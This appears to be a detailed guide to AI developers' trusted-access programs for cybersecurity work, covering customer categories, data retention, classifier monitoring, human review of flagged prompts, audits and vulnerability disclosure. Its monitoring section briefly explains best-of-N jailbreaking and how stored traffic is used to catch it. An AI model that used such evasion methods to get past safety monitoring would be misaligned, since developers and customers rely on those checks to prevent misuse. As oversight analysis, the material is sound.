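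In a managed service, the participant's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as the written report from a penetration test. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Test reports often contain working demonstrations, and it is not entirely clear whether exploit code written by Claude counts as finished work. Code that a tester has checked and included in the report probably does, whereas a log of the model's session would be raw output.

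In a constrained product, customers use a tool that runs on the model, but they cannot instruct the model or read its unprocessed answers. Under Anthropic's October edition, a scanner or code-review tool counts as a product even if the customer can only start or configure it. Anthropic was not yet reviewing products then. By 2 December it was accepting applications for constrained products, but only with Defense Access and data retention. A testing firm with Red Team Access therefore cannot offer that tier's capabilities through a product, but it can apply to use them in a managed service.

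Every other customer-facing product is unconstrained, including assistants that let customers type their own instructions and tools that display the model's answers as written. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products.

An applicant for a managed service explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. An applicant for a product describes who uses the product and how. Both applications require a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off. In October, applicants for a managed service also had to confirm six security commitments, which the help page did not list. The officer's sign-off probably makes someone senior answerable for those commitments.

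The applicant must also accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, which was not in Anthropic's public index of terms on 5 December 2026. A firm cannot edit or withdraw its application after submitting it, so its lawyers should read the addendum in the Verification Portal before then, particularly any clauses on liability and clients' data.

Who the clients are can also matter. In October, Anthropic said it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the risk that others will repurpose the capabilities.

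### Whether a consultancy may use Daybreak for a client

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to consultancies. Suppose a consultancy has Daybreak Red, and a client gives it written permission to test a server. The addendum seems to allow this, because the consultancy's own personnel would do the work and Approved Use Cases include authorized, real-world security testing. The client would receive a report, which is arguably not "access to the capabilities" of the model. OpenAI's help page also allows participants to work on systems they do not own, with explicit authorization.

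In its onboarding guide, OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work, which it defines to exclude "externally offered security services." A paid penetration test is such a service. On its help page, OpenAI says participants cannot use Daybreak for their customers and suggests the partner program for externally facing work.

These rules are compatible if permission determines which systems a participant may test and the internal-use rule determines who may benefit from the testing. A hospital could then test a supplier's server to protect itself, with the supplier's consent, but a consultancy could not test the same server for a fee. This is the most likely reading, because a separate partner route for managed services would otherwise have little purpose.

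The weakness of this reading is that the clearest restriction is in a help article, which is not on OpenAI's list of contractual policies. The August addendum has no equivalent sentence for ordinary participants. Its government section expressly lets contractors and security vendors use the access to support an approved government scope, but the addendum neither grants nor plainly refuses that permission for work for private clients.

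The consultancy's application may help settle whether it can use the access for client work, since the answers on the form are part of the contract. If the consultancy described client testing there and OpenAI confirmed that use in writing, it has a good argument that the work is permitted. Without that confirmation, it should treat client work as outside ordinary Daybreak access and seek partner status or written consent.

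A client might instead get its own Daybreak access and add an outside consultant as a user, but this may not be allowed either. OpenAI does not define "personnel" in the addendum, so it is unclear whether the word covers a contractor working under the client's direction. If the consultant counts as a third party, sharing a login with them would break the ban on sharing credentials. Anthropic explicitly tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

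#### The partner route

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways for partners to serve customers, which resemble two of Anthropic's categories. In managed services, trained partner staff operate the model and customers receive the results. In product integrations, the partner builds approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". The partners announced in August included the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps and the accounting groups EY, KPMG and PwC. OpenAI says that partners can use Blue or Red, depending on the work, and that Red is suitable for clients' penetration tests. Safeguards for an engagement "can include" a defined scope, logging and human oversight, but OpenAI does not publicly commit to a fixed set.

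OpenAI may be more flexible than Anthropic about products. It lists Cisco as validating both Blue and Red in scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents, whereas Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) counted more than 35 products and partner-operated services in the network.

OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* is an interest form for "a future phase" of the program and doesn't guarantee participation. If the proposed work is a good fit, OpenAI contacts the company and the two develop the offering together. Anthropic has an open application for managed services and aims to decide in about a week, so a small consultancy may be able to serve clients with Claude while still waiting to hear from OpenAI.

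### Example: a 90-person testing firm

Suppose a security testing firm has 90 employees, 12 of whom are administrators of its Claude Console organization. It sells manual penetration tests and a vulnerability scanner, and wants Red Team Access.

The firm cannot enrol everyone, because the limit is 75. Its administrators take 12 seats, which leaves 63 for the other 78 employees, so at least 15 people must go without. If 60 of the 78 are testers, the firm uses 72 seats and has three to spare. If 64 of them are testers, enrolling them all brings the total to 76 and cuts off the firm's workspaces, possibly in the middle of a client's test. (This assumes that an administrator who also tests counts once.)

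If nine of the firm's 12 administrators do no testing and give up the role, the firm has 72 seats for other testers. Once all 75 seats are in use, making an office manager an administrator would put the firm over the limit. Spare seats cannot go to sales staff, because only members of the testing team named in the application qualify. Other employees who do security work can use Defense Access in a separate workspace. Anthropic describes counting administrators toward the limit for the Console, but does not state whether owners of a Claude Enterprise account also take seats.

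To qualify for Red Team Access, the firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a CREST testing accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one can submit several other items, including evidence that at least two of its testers hold offensive security certifications. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks but was taking longer in December. Once approved, the firm can apply to serve clients. Until that second approval, it can use its new access only for internal work, such as testing its own systems.

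The table classifies the firm's services and some variants of the scanner. The OpenAI column assumes that the firm has no written consent for client work beyond ordinary Daybreak access.

| Service | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Manual test, with a report reviewed by staff | Managed service; needs its own approval | Managed service through the partner program |
| Scanner that customers start, with processed findings | Constrained product; Defense Access and data retention only | Product integration through the partner program |
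| Scanner with a chat window or raw model output | Unconstrained product; not available | Doubtful, because partners provide bounded workflows and curated outputs |
| Scanner run only by the firm's staff, who review the results | Probably part of a managed service | Probably a managed service through the partner program |

The scanner needs the most thought. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, but a scanner that writes a new exploit to prove each flaw may need Red Team capabilities, which Anthropic does not offer in products. The firm could reserve exploit writing for its own testers and describe it in the managed-service application. Customers would then receive confirmed findings after a human review, which would take longer than an automatic scan. The data retention requirement could also rule out the constrained product for clients whose contracts forbid outside storage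 of their code.

While these applications are pending, the firm can still run the customer scanner on Claude with the standard safeguards. It would keep that traffic in a separate Console workspace without CVP access.

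## How the developer checks compliance: logging, retention, human review and audit

OpenAI and Anthropic check compliance mainly by scanning prompts and outputs, storing them for a time, and letting staff read some of the suspicious ones. They rely on these methods because they can see the traffic to their own models but not what a tester does with a finished exploit, and they may never see the target owner's written permission. For most other matters, they depend on documents and statements from the participant. Storage is contentious because a security tester's prompts can contain a client's code, passwords and unfixed flaws.

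### A prompt's path from submission to deletion

A tester with Anthropic's Red Team Access might ask Claude Mythos 5.2 to write an exploit for a flaw in their own company's payment server. Automated classifiers check the exchange while the model works and may block the answer even though the tester is approved for access. If they don't block it, the tester gets the exploit and Anthropic keeps a copy of the prompt and the output.

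Anthropic normally keeps this material for 30 days for its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. During that time, automated systems look for patterns across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognize from a single request.

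By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small set of approved reviewers can open it. A log that they cannot alter or suppress records each access. Reviewers can see what the tester typed but not the permission given by the owner of the tested system.

Anthropic automatically deletes the conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The retention article gives no time limit for flagged material. In 2025, Anthropic's general rule for commercial customers allowed it to keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A participant should ask whether those periods apply to its program access, since flagged prompts are likely to include the participant's most sensitive work.

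OpenAI's process is similar. When its monitoring detects unsafe activity, OpenAI may block the output, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case, using both automated and human review, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra adds that the company can adjust how a model behaves for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. When a Daybreak tier reduces a model's refusals, OpenAI stops fewer requests at the start, so this monitoring matters more.

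### Anthropic's retention rules and the exemption

Many large companies have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic used to exclude organizations with ZDR from the CVP. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the old single-level program, told them they were not eligible and referred them to a sales representative.

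Two of Anthropic's current rules restrict ZDR. The first requires data retention for everyone enrolled in the CVP, so that Anthropic can monitor for cyber misuse. The second applies to Covered Models, which Anthropic designates because their abilities create a higher risk if misused. Under section F of the *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may keep and review their prompts, outputs and other usage data on those models. The clause expressly overrides any ZDR promise that Anthropic has made to them.

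As of early December, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed three versions each of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, but no Opus or Sonnet models. A company with ZDR can therefore use Opus 5.5 for ordinary work without having its data stored, but the CVP rule normally requires retention if the company wants loosened cyber safeguards on that model. The CVP help page does not specify how long Anthropic keeps Opus and Sonnet data under that rule. For Covered Models, Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum and makes an exception for safety investigations.

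A company can allow data retention for some of its work and keep zero data retention (ZDR) for the rest. On Anthropic's platform, the setting applies to a workspace, so a firm can turn on retention for its red team and leave it off for its lawyers' workspace. On Microsoft Foundry, it applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with ZDR needs a second subscription to use Covered Models.

If Anthropic has exempted an organization from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models, the organization can use every model in the CVP with ZDR, but only for internal use. These exemptions are for customers with strict privacy or regulatory duties. Anthropic contacts eligible customers directly or considers requests. An exemption affects only storage and the review of stored data, so real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply. Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including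 in response to misuse.

The exemption covers only internal use, so a bank that tests its own systems may qualify, but a consultancy that tests them for the bank does not. Testing firms therefore have the weakest claim to ZDR, even though they handle the most confidential material belonging to other people. Anthropic also requires retention for constrained products.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

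Anthropic intends the exemption to last only until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account and encrypt it with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as developing offensive cyber capabilities or using stolen credentials. These systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

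Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a participant that chooses only the storage may still be subject to review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported.

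Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. On 2 December, the CVP help page still stated that participants could use EFS once it was generally available. Until Anthropic changes that, a participant without an exemption should plan on ordinary retention.

EFS is well suited to catching an intruder with a stolen key or an employee who misuses the company's access, because the employer wants to know about both. It is less suited to catching a dishonest organization, which would receive the warning about itself. In its announcement, Anthropic did not specify how much of each flag its own staff also receive, or explain how the system treats a CVP participant whose approved job may be developing offensive tools.

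### Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

A participant's choice of cloud provider can determine whether they get access. On Amazon Bedrock, stored data from Covered Models stays within Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic's reviewers cannot yet examine automated safety flags on Bedrock, and Anthropic requires this review in the CVP by default. Ordinary Bedrock customers therefore cannot join, even if they are willing to let Anthropic read their prompts.

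For now, Bedrock customers can use the CVP only if they have a retention exemption, because Anthropic has already agreed to do without human review of exempt customers' stored data. Others can wait for EFS or use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service on which Anthropic handles the retained data itself. A company whose tools depend on Bedrock should check its eligibility before applying.

On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, participants can join the CVP by sharing data with Anthropic. They link each project in the Verification Portal, turn on their access tier, accept the Advanced AI Safety Addendum, and then set Anthropic as the recipient of the shared data. They must repeat the last step for every model and location, so a team using two models in both the EU and the US would need four settings per project. Missing one could leave that combination without CVP access.

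The data-sharing step seems to provide the human review that Bedrock lacks. But according to Anthropic's retention article, data from Covered Models stays in Google's cloud, which seems to conflict with sharing it. Google may give Anthropic's reviewers access to the data there, or it may send them copies of flagged conversations. A participant whose clients restrict where their data goes should find out from Google or Anthropic which applies before turning sharing on. In either case, section F commits Anthropic to handling the data on the customer's behalf under their data processing agreement.

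### OpenAI's rules and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and responses in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention (ZDR), which requires separate approval. Customers who get ZDR take on more responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

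ZDR also does not cover every feature. If a tester uploads a client's source code through the API's file service, a copy stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the tester set. OpenAI's hosted agents service also stores its working data until it is deleted. Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are another exception, because OpenAI must report them by law. This could affect incident responders who examine seized or compromised computers.

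A company that uses GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR must also set up Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced the system on 19 August. Older ZDR safeguards examined each interaction separately and then discarded it. With PSP, the customer keeps the content in storage it controls, where automated systems compare related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can act on that signal, but its staff cannot read the prompts unless the customer shares them, for example in an appeal.

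Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the system as an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer's use of a model, with advance written notice. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted form, which human reviewers cannot access unless the law requires it. If necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI may instead impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read the content its classifiers flag.

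The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | How long | What the developer's staff can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP default, Covered Models | Anthropic or the cloud provider | At least 30 days | Flagged content |
| CVP with a retention exemption | Not stored by Anthropic | None | No stored content |
| EFS with all three options | Customer's cloud account | A rolling window; no length announced | No review by Anthropic's staff required |
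| OpenAI API default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Logged prompts and responses, where needed for enforcement |
| OpenAI ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Length not in the announcement | Category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI | No period on its API data page | Flagged content |

Some human reviewers work for outside companies. OpenAI's list of sub-processors includes an outside review platform that may receive samples of flagged content and keep them during review. A testing firm that has promised to give a client the name of every company that may handle the client's data should check that list.

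Neither developer needs to train models on this material to monitor it. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic may train on a business customer's data if the customer turns on its Development Partner Mode. A security team should leave both options off. Individuals have less protection. ZDR has never been available on the consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Consumer users of both companies' products control training through an account setting, which they should check before pasting in anything confidential.

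### The conflict with client confidentiality

A penetration tester often has to show the model sensitive details of the system being tested. For a bank's payment system, these may include source code, a configuration file with a working password, and a description of a flaw that lets an outsider move money. Anyone who stole that conversation from the developer would have much of what they needed to attack the bank. Coordinated disclosure often allows 90 days for a fix, so if Anthropic keeps the conversation for 30 days, the flaw may remain unfixed that whole time.

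The tester may also have no right to share the data. Confidentiality agreements often restrict disclosure to third parties, and some clients require their approval before any new company handles their information. Anthropic's customers told it that adding another data vendor meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts. They also objected to outside reviewers. Some of these customers must follow rules on who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and they already have staff with the necessary training and clearance.

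Storing client content also creates a risk of government access. A court order or other legal demand could require the developer to hand over content it has stored, and the client might not hear about it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts.

Developers argue for storing data because some attacks are visible only across several conversations. An attacker can ask for a scanner on Monday, a login bypass on Tuesday and a tool for copying data on Wednesday, each from a different account. Anthropic says that theft of enterprise customers' credentials is particularly hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. This reason applies strongly to trusted access, because a stolen account has fewer blocks. But Anthropic gave no figures in its EFS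 announcement for how many cases stored data had revealed that real-time checks missed, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days of retention is justified.

EFS and PSP show that some of the conflict comes from who holds the data rather than from monitoring itself. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, supported EFS because the bank's logs stay under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. This arrangement solves most of the problem for a bank testing its own systems. But a consultancy that stores the logs in its own cloud still has to justify holding the client's data there, and the automated system still processes that data.

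Until a testing firm has access to such an arrangement, it can ask clients for specific consent to the developer's storage and review. It can also limit the client information it sends by replacing passwords with dummy values, changing the client's name and addresses, and showing the model only the relevant function. This takes more care with an AI agent, which may open files that nobody thought to remove. The firm should strip secrets from the working copy before the agent starts and ask the client to change any password that still gets through.

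### Why most flagged participants may be honest

A flag should not lead straight to suspension, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program has 5,000 participants, 10 of whom are abusing their access. The flagging system is fairly accurate: it catches 80% of the abusers and wrongly flags 2% of honest participants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
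| Honest | about 100 | about 4,890 | 4,990 |
| Total | about 108 | about 4,892 | 5,000 |

Only 8 of the 108 flagged participants, about 7%, are abusive. The system wrongly flags a small share of honest participants, but they outnumber abusers by so much that most flags are wrong. Automatic suspension would cut off about 12 honest participants for every abuser it stopped, possibly including a hospital's team during an attack. It would also miss two abusers.

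Good vetting makes each flag less likely to be correct. If the developer had vetted badly and admitted 100 abusers, the same system would flag 80 of them and 98 honest participants, so about 45% of its flags would be correct. With only 10 abusers, the developer could reach about 44% if it cut the false-flag rate to 0.2%. Cutting the rate that far would be difficult in these programs because authorized attacks look much like real ones. A 2% false-flag rate might well be too low for red teams and too high for teams that only review code.

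If the 2% false-flag rate is monthly and each month is independent, about 22% of honest participants would get at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the same offensive security teams would probably get flagged repeatedly, so fewer participants would be affected, but some would face frequent interruptions.

Human review gives the developer a much better basis for action. If reviewers confirm 7 of the 8 abusers and clear 95 of the 100 honest participants, 12 cases remain, and 7 of them are abusive. Suspending everyone left would still cut off 5 honest participants, so the developer should ask for an explanation first when the delay is safe. A brief automatic hold makes more sense when a single API key suddenly appears on an unfamiliar network, because waiting could do a lot of harm and the owner can usually switch to another key.

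The privacy arrangements affect this second step. With ordinary retention, a reviewer can read the flagged conversation and may find the name of an approved test in it. With PSP, OpenAI has a category and a severity level, which could be the same for an abuser and an honest red team, so it must judge from repeated alerts, other account information and whatever the participant agrees to share. ZDR protects the client's data but leaves the participant with more to prove after a false flag.

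### What a developer can demand in an audit

Monitoring covers what passes through the model. An audit would examine the participant's records, systems or offices, and could reveal things that never appear in a prompt, such as whether a tester has had a background check. The published terms let the developers ask for a good deal of information but do not give them a right to inspect these directly.

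| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Accurate answers on the form, identity checks and any clarification requested | Identity or business verification and a statement that the required security controls are in place |
| Extra proof for advanced work | Information about the organization's security capabilities and intended work | For Red Team Access, items such as certificates, proof of accreditation or a redacted test report |
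| During access | Updates to the answers, further information, and "additional documentation or assurances" | May review access at any time; no list of documents it can demand later |
| Inspection of the participant's logs or premises | No clause in the TAC addendum | No clause in the *Service Specific Terms* or on the CVP help page |

Developers rely for much of their compliance checking on attestations, which are formal statements that something is true, without an inspection to confirm it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI let organizations attest that their single sign-on system included phishing-resistant login. Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access attest to background checks and outbound network controls. Some controls are easier to verify. Anthropic's developer console can detect a workspace whose API keys break the rules, and OpenAI can reject a request from an address outside its approved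 list, but neither method would show whether a background check took place.

Under the TAC addendum, OpenAI may require documents "to permit continued TAC", so a participant that refuses to send its test records risks losing access. Applicants also accept on the current form that OpenAI may ask for more information after granting access. But the risk of losing access gives OpenAI leverage only while the participant wants to stay in the program. A firm that has already obtained the exploits it wanted could leave, and the addendum gives OpenAI no express right to search its computers afterwards.

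OpenAI's supplier security terms require suppliers to create and keep audit records for the systems they use to serve OpenAI. The addendum places no such duty on Daybreak participants, even though some of them use the model to write working exploits. A logging duty would add little work for most security firms, since they already keep such records, and it would give OpenAI specific logs to request when it investigates a flag.

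An inspection right could still exist in a document that is not public, such as Anthropic's CVP terms, its Cyber Defender Partner Addendum or the agreements that OpenAI negotiates with large customers. A participant should search these documents for "audit", "inspect", "records" and "assessment" before signing. If it finds an inspection clause, it should try to limit inspections to its use of the program and protect other clients' information. A testing firm that agrees to open all its files could breach its contracts with every client.

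### Which logs a participant should keep

Since an honest participant may well face a false flag, it should be able to show who made a request, what the work was for and who had authorized it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reported that OpenAI advises teams to monitor the actions of AI agents and define which systems and actions they have authorized. The published terms do not prescribe a format, but these records would answer most questions:

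- the signed permission for each test and any later changes to it, or a dated copy of the bug bounty rules
- a job number that connects each model session to that permission
- the user, the API project or workspace, the model, the time with its time zone, and the request ID
- prompts, outputs and agent commands, with passwords removed where possible
- network logs from the testing machines, which show the addresses they contacted
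- a history of who had access and when an administrator added or removed them
- notes of any accident or step outside the scope, including when the tester stopped and whom they told

Suppose Anthropic asks about an exploit that a security firm's tester requested at 14:10 on 3 November. The firm looks up the request ID, finds the job number and sends the page of the permission that lists the target server. It also sends a network log showing that the test machine contacted only that server. It can black out the client's name and unrelated targets at first, and offer more detail later if the reviewer needs it. Simply assuring Anthropic that the firm does authorized testing would be much less useful, because an abuser would make the same claim.

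The permission must come before the test. Firms can make their logs more credible by sending them automatically to storage that testers cannot edit and that someone outside the testing team controls. A developer has good reason to doubt a spreadsheet that a tester filled in after receiving a warning.

Thirty days is too short a time to keep these records, because Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer and a client or system owner may complain months after a test. The firm should agree a longer period with its client, encrypt the logs and keep each client's records separate. It need not keep every password or stolen record found during the test, since a note of what the tester found, where and when will usually be enough to prove the finding. Complete session logs matter most for participants with ZDR, because the developer has no copy it could use to clear them.

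## What must be reported: discovered vulnerabilities and suspected misuse

OpenAI requires participants to tell it, without being asked, if someone misuses their access or if an answer on their application form stops being true. No public term of Daybreak, the CVP or Project Glasswing requires a participant who finds a flaw in another company's software to tell that company.

### What participants must tell the AI developer

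Under the TAC addendum, a participant must notify OpenAI "immediately" if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorized access to its approved credentials or unauthorized use of them. This includes any use of the program for a purpose that is not an Approved Use Case. The duty covers misuse by the participant's own staff as well as stolen keys. If a hospital's tester tries an exploit on a neighbouring clinic's server out of curiosity, the hospital must report the incident as soon as it reasonably suspects it.

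Honest mistakes probably count too, since the clause makes no exception for accidents. An AI agent that scans the wrong range of addresses, for example, has tested systems without authorization. OpenAI does not define "immediately" in the addendum or name a contact for these reports. A sensible participant would find out in advance whom to contact. If it suspected misuse, it would disable the key first, then write to OpenAI the same day with what it knows and send the rest later.

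The duty to report changed answers covers "any information" on the form that is no longer accurate, as well as "material changes". The person who signs the form also promises to send such corrections promptly. The form asks about the organization, its main contact and its planned use. Under a literal reading, a company would commit a material breach by not reporting that its main contact had left. A court might well disagree, but emailing the correction is easier than arguing the point.

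Anthropic's CVP help page does not state a duty to report discovered vulnerabilities or suspected misuse. The terms that applicants accept in the Verification Portal may contain both duties, so participants should check them. The page also has no procedure for reporting later changes to an application. In its general usage policy, Anthropic invites users to email it about harmful outputs, but this does not oblige them to report misuse. A participant's main contract may separately require it to report a compromised account.

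| What has happened | OpenAI's TAC addendum | CVP, public documents | Glasswing, public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misused the access | Tell OpenAI immediately | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| An application answer has changed | Tell OpenAI in writing | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| A tester found a flaw in another company's software | No duty to tell the maker | No duty to tell the maker | No duty to tell the maker |

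### Whether a participant must tell the software's maker

In the addendum, OpenAI mentions "responsible disclosure" only as an example of permitted work. Anthropic likewise treats coordinated disclosure (telling the maker privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay) as optional. A participant that finds a critical flaw during an authorized test could therefore keep quiet about it without breaking any public term of either program. Selling the flaw to criminals would break the rules, since both developers prohibit helping people break into systems.

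Other agreements may cover what the access agreement leaves out. A bug bounty usually requires the finder to report through a particular channel and wait before publishing. A hospital's purchase contract may require the hospital to tell the supplier about flaws.

A testing firm can have the opposite problem. If it finds a flaw in a commercial database while testing a bank, its confidentiality agreement with the bank may forbid it to tell the database's maker, even though thousands of other companies run the same software. The firm should settle in the engagement contract who will report flaws in third-party products and how soon, because negotiating this after finding a flaw could leave the other users exposed for longer.

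### How Anthropic changed the Glasswing confidentiality rules

When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, partners' agreements restricted what they could share. Quartz reported that this earlier policy required partners to keep findings inside the program. The exact wording is not public, so it is unclear whether a partner could tell an outside company about a flaw in that company's product.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to a non-disclosure agreement. He said it prevented participants from sharing critical flaws with any other organization, and asked Anthropic to nullify that part. He wrote that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller organizations that rely on similar software. He wanted findings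 to reach "known, trusted organizations" after vetting, as well as government agencies. In the letter, reproduced in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he also asked OpenAI to allow the same sharing in Trusted Access for Cyber.

On 18 May, Anthropic confirmed that it was revising its position. Partners could now share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). They could also generally reveal that they belonged to Glasswing.

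Anthropic disputed part of Gottheimer's description. Its spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA, but that Anthropic had built confidentiality protections into the agreements at partners' request. The partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried about being targeted by attackers. Anthropic said it had adapted the protections as the program matured so that key information could spread more widely.

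Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change, but the dates make that doubtful. Quartz reported that Gottheimer sent it on Monday 18 May, while Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rules the week before. Anthropic may have known of Gottheimer's concerns earlier. Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

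The revision removed a restriction, but the terms Anthropic has described still do not require partners to warn anyone. OpenAI's August addendum has no clause that stops participants from sharing their findings.

### Secrecy before a patch and early warning

The argument for secrecy is that a published flaw helps attackers at once but helps defenders only when they can act on it. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched at Glasswing's launch. Publishing the details then would have given criminals a list of flaws they could exploit. AI has also reduced the skill needed to exploit them. Quartz reported Anthropic's figure that Mythos could write a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, and less careful users will eventually have similar models.

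But secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that models were increasingly rediscovering the same flaws, but it gave no rate, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical flaw now stays private. If that time is short, a hospital that has not been told about the flaw is exposed and has no chance to protect itself.

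An early warning can be useful even without a patch, because users can often reduce the danger by turning off the affected feature, blocking outside connections to it or watching its logs for break-ins. They don't need the exploit code for this, so a participant can send the full report to the maker and give other users only the product's name and the protective step. Even that gives a capable attacker a place to look, so the warning should go to a small group first unless attacks have already started.

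### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure tries to give the maker time to fix a flaw without letting it delay forever. It usually works like this:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and checks which versions it affects.
2. The finder reports it through the maker's private channel, such as a security email address, and proposes a publication date.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and works on a patch. If the maker does not reply, the finder can ask an outside coordinator, such as a national cybersecurity agency, to make contact.
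4. The maker releases the patch with a notice to users, often with a number from the CVE catalogue.
5. The finder publishes the full technical details after users have had time to install the patch.

A useful report includes the flaw's likely impact, the affected versions and steps to reproduce it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer also reviews each automated finding before OpenAI sends it. Finders should also read the maker's current instructions. For example, Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October 2026.

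#### The developers' own deadlines

Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines. The table is based on Anthropic's November announcement and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Anthropic, reports until 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
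|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed deadline |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed deadline |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without the maker's consent |
| Maker does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May tell authorities or publish |
| Full details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days | No fixed delay |

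If the maker is close to a fix as the deadline approaches, Anthropic may grant another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in an internet standard. If Anthropic and the maker disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maker's rating. From January, that rating can determine whether the maker has 30 days or 45.

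The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not specify a deadline for these findings.

OpenAI gives the maker more control over disclosure. It usually publishes a vulnerability only with the maker's explicit consent, with exceptions for active attacks, legal duties and makers that do not respond or take appropriate action. This avoids exposing users just because an arbitrary deadline has passed, but it gives a slow maker less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

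Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each cover only flaws that the company itself discovers, so neither binds participants. A security firm that uses either company's model to find a flaw may choose a disclosure period of 30 days, 90 days or some other length, subject to its contracts and the law.

The policies do not bind the developers tightly either. OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from its policy and states that the policy creates no contract. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws after its own 90-day deadline had passed, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have helped users who were waiting for patches, but a software maker that noticed the delay has less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

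### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic publishes running totals for flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the numbers on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
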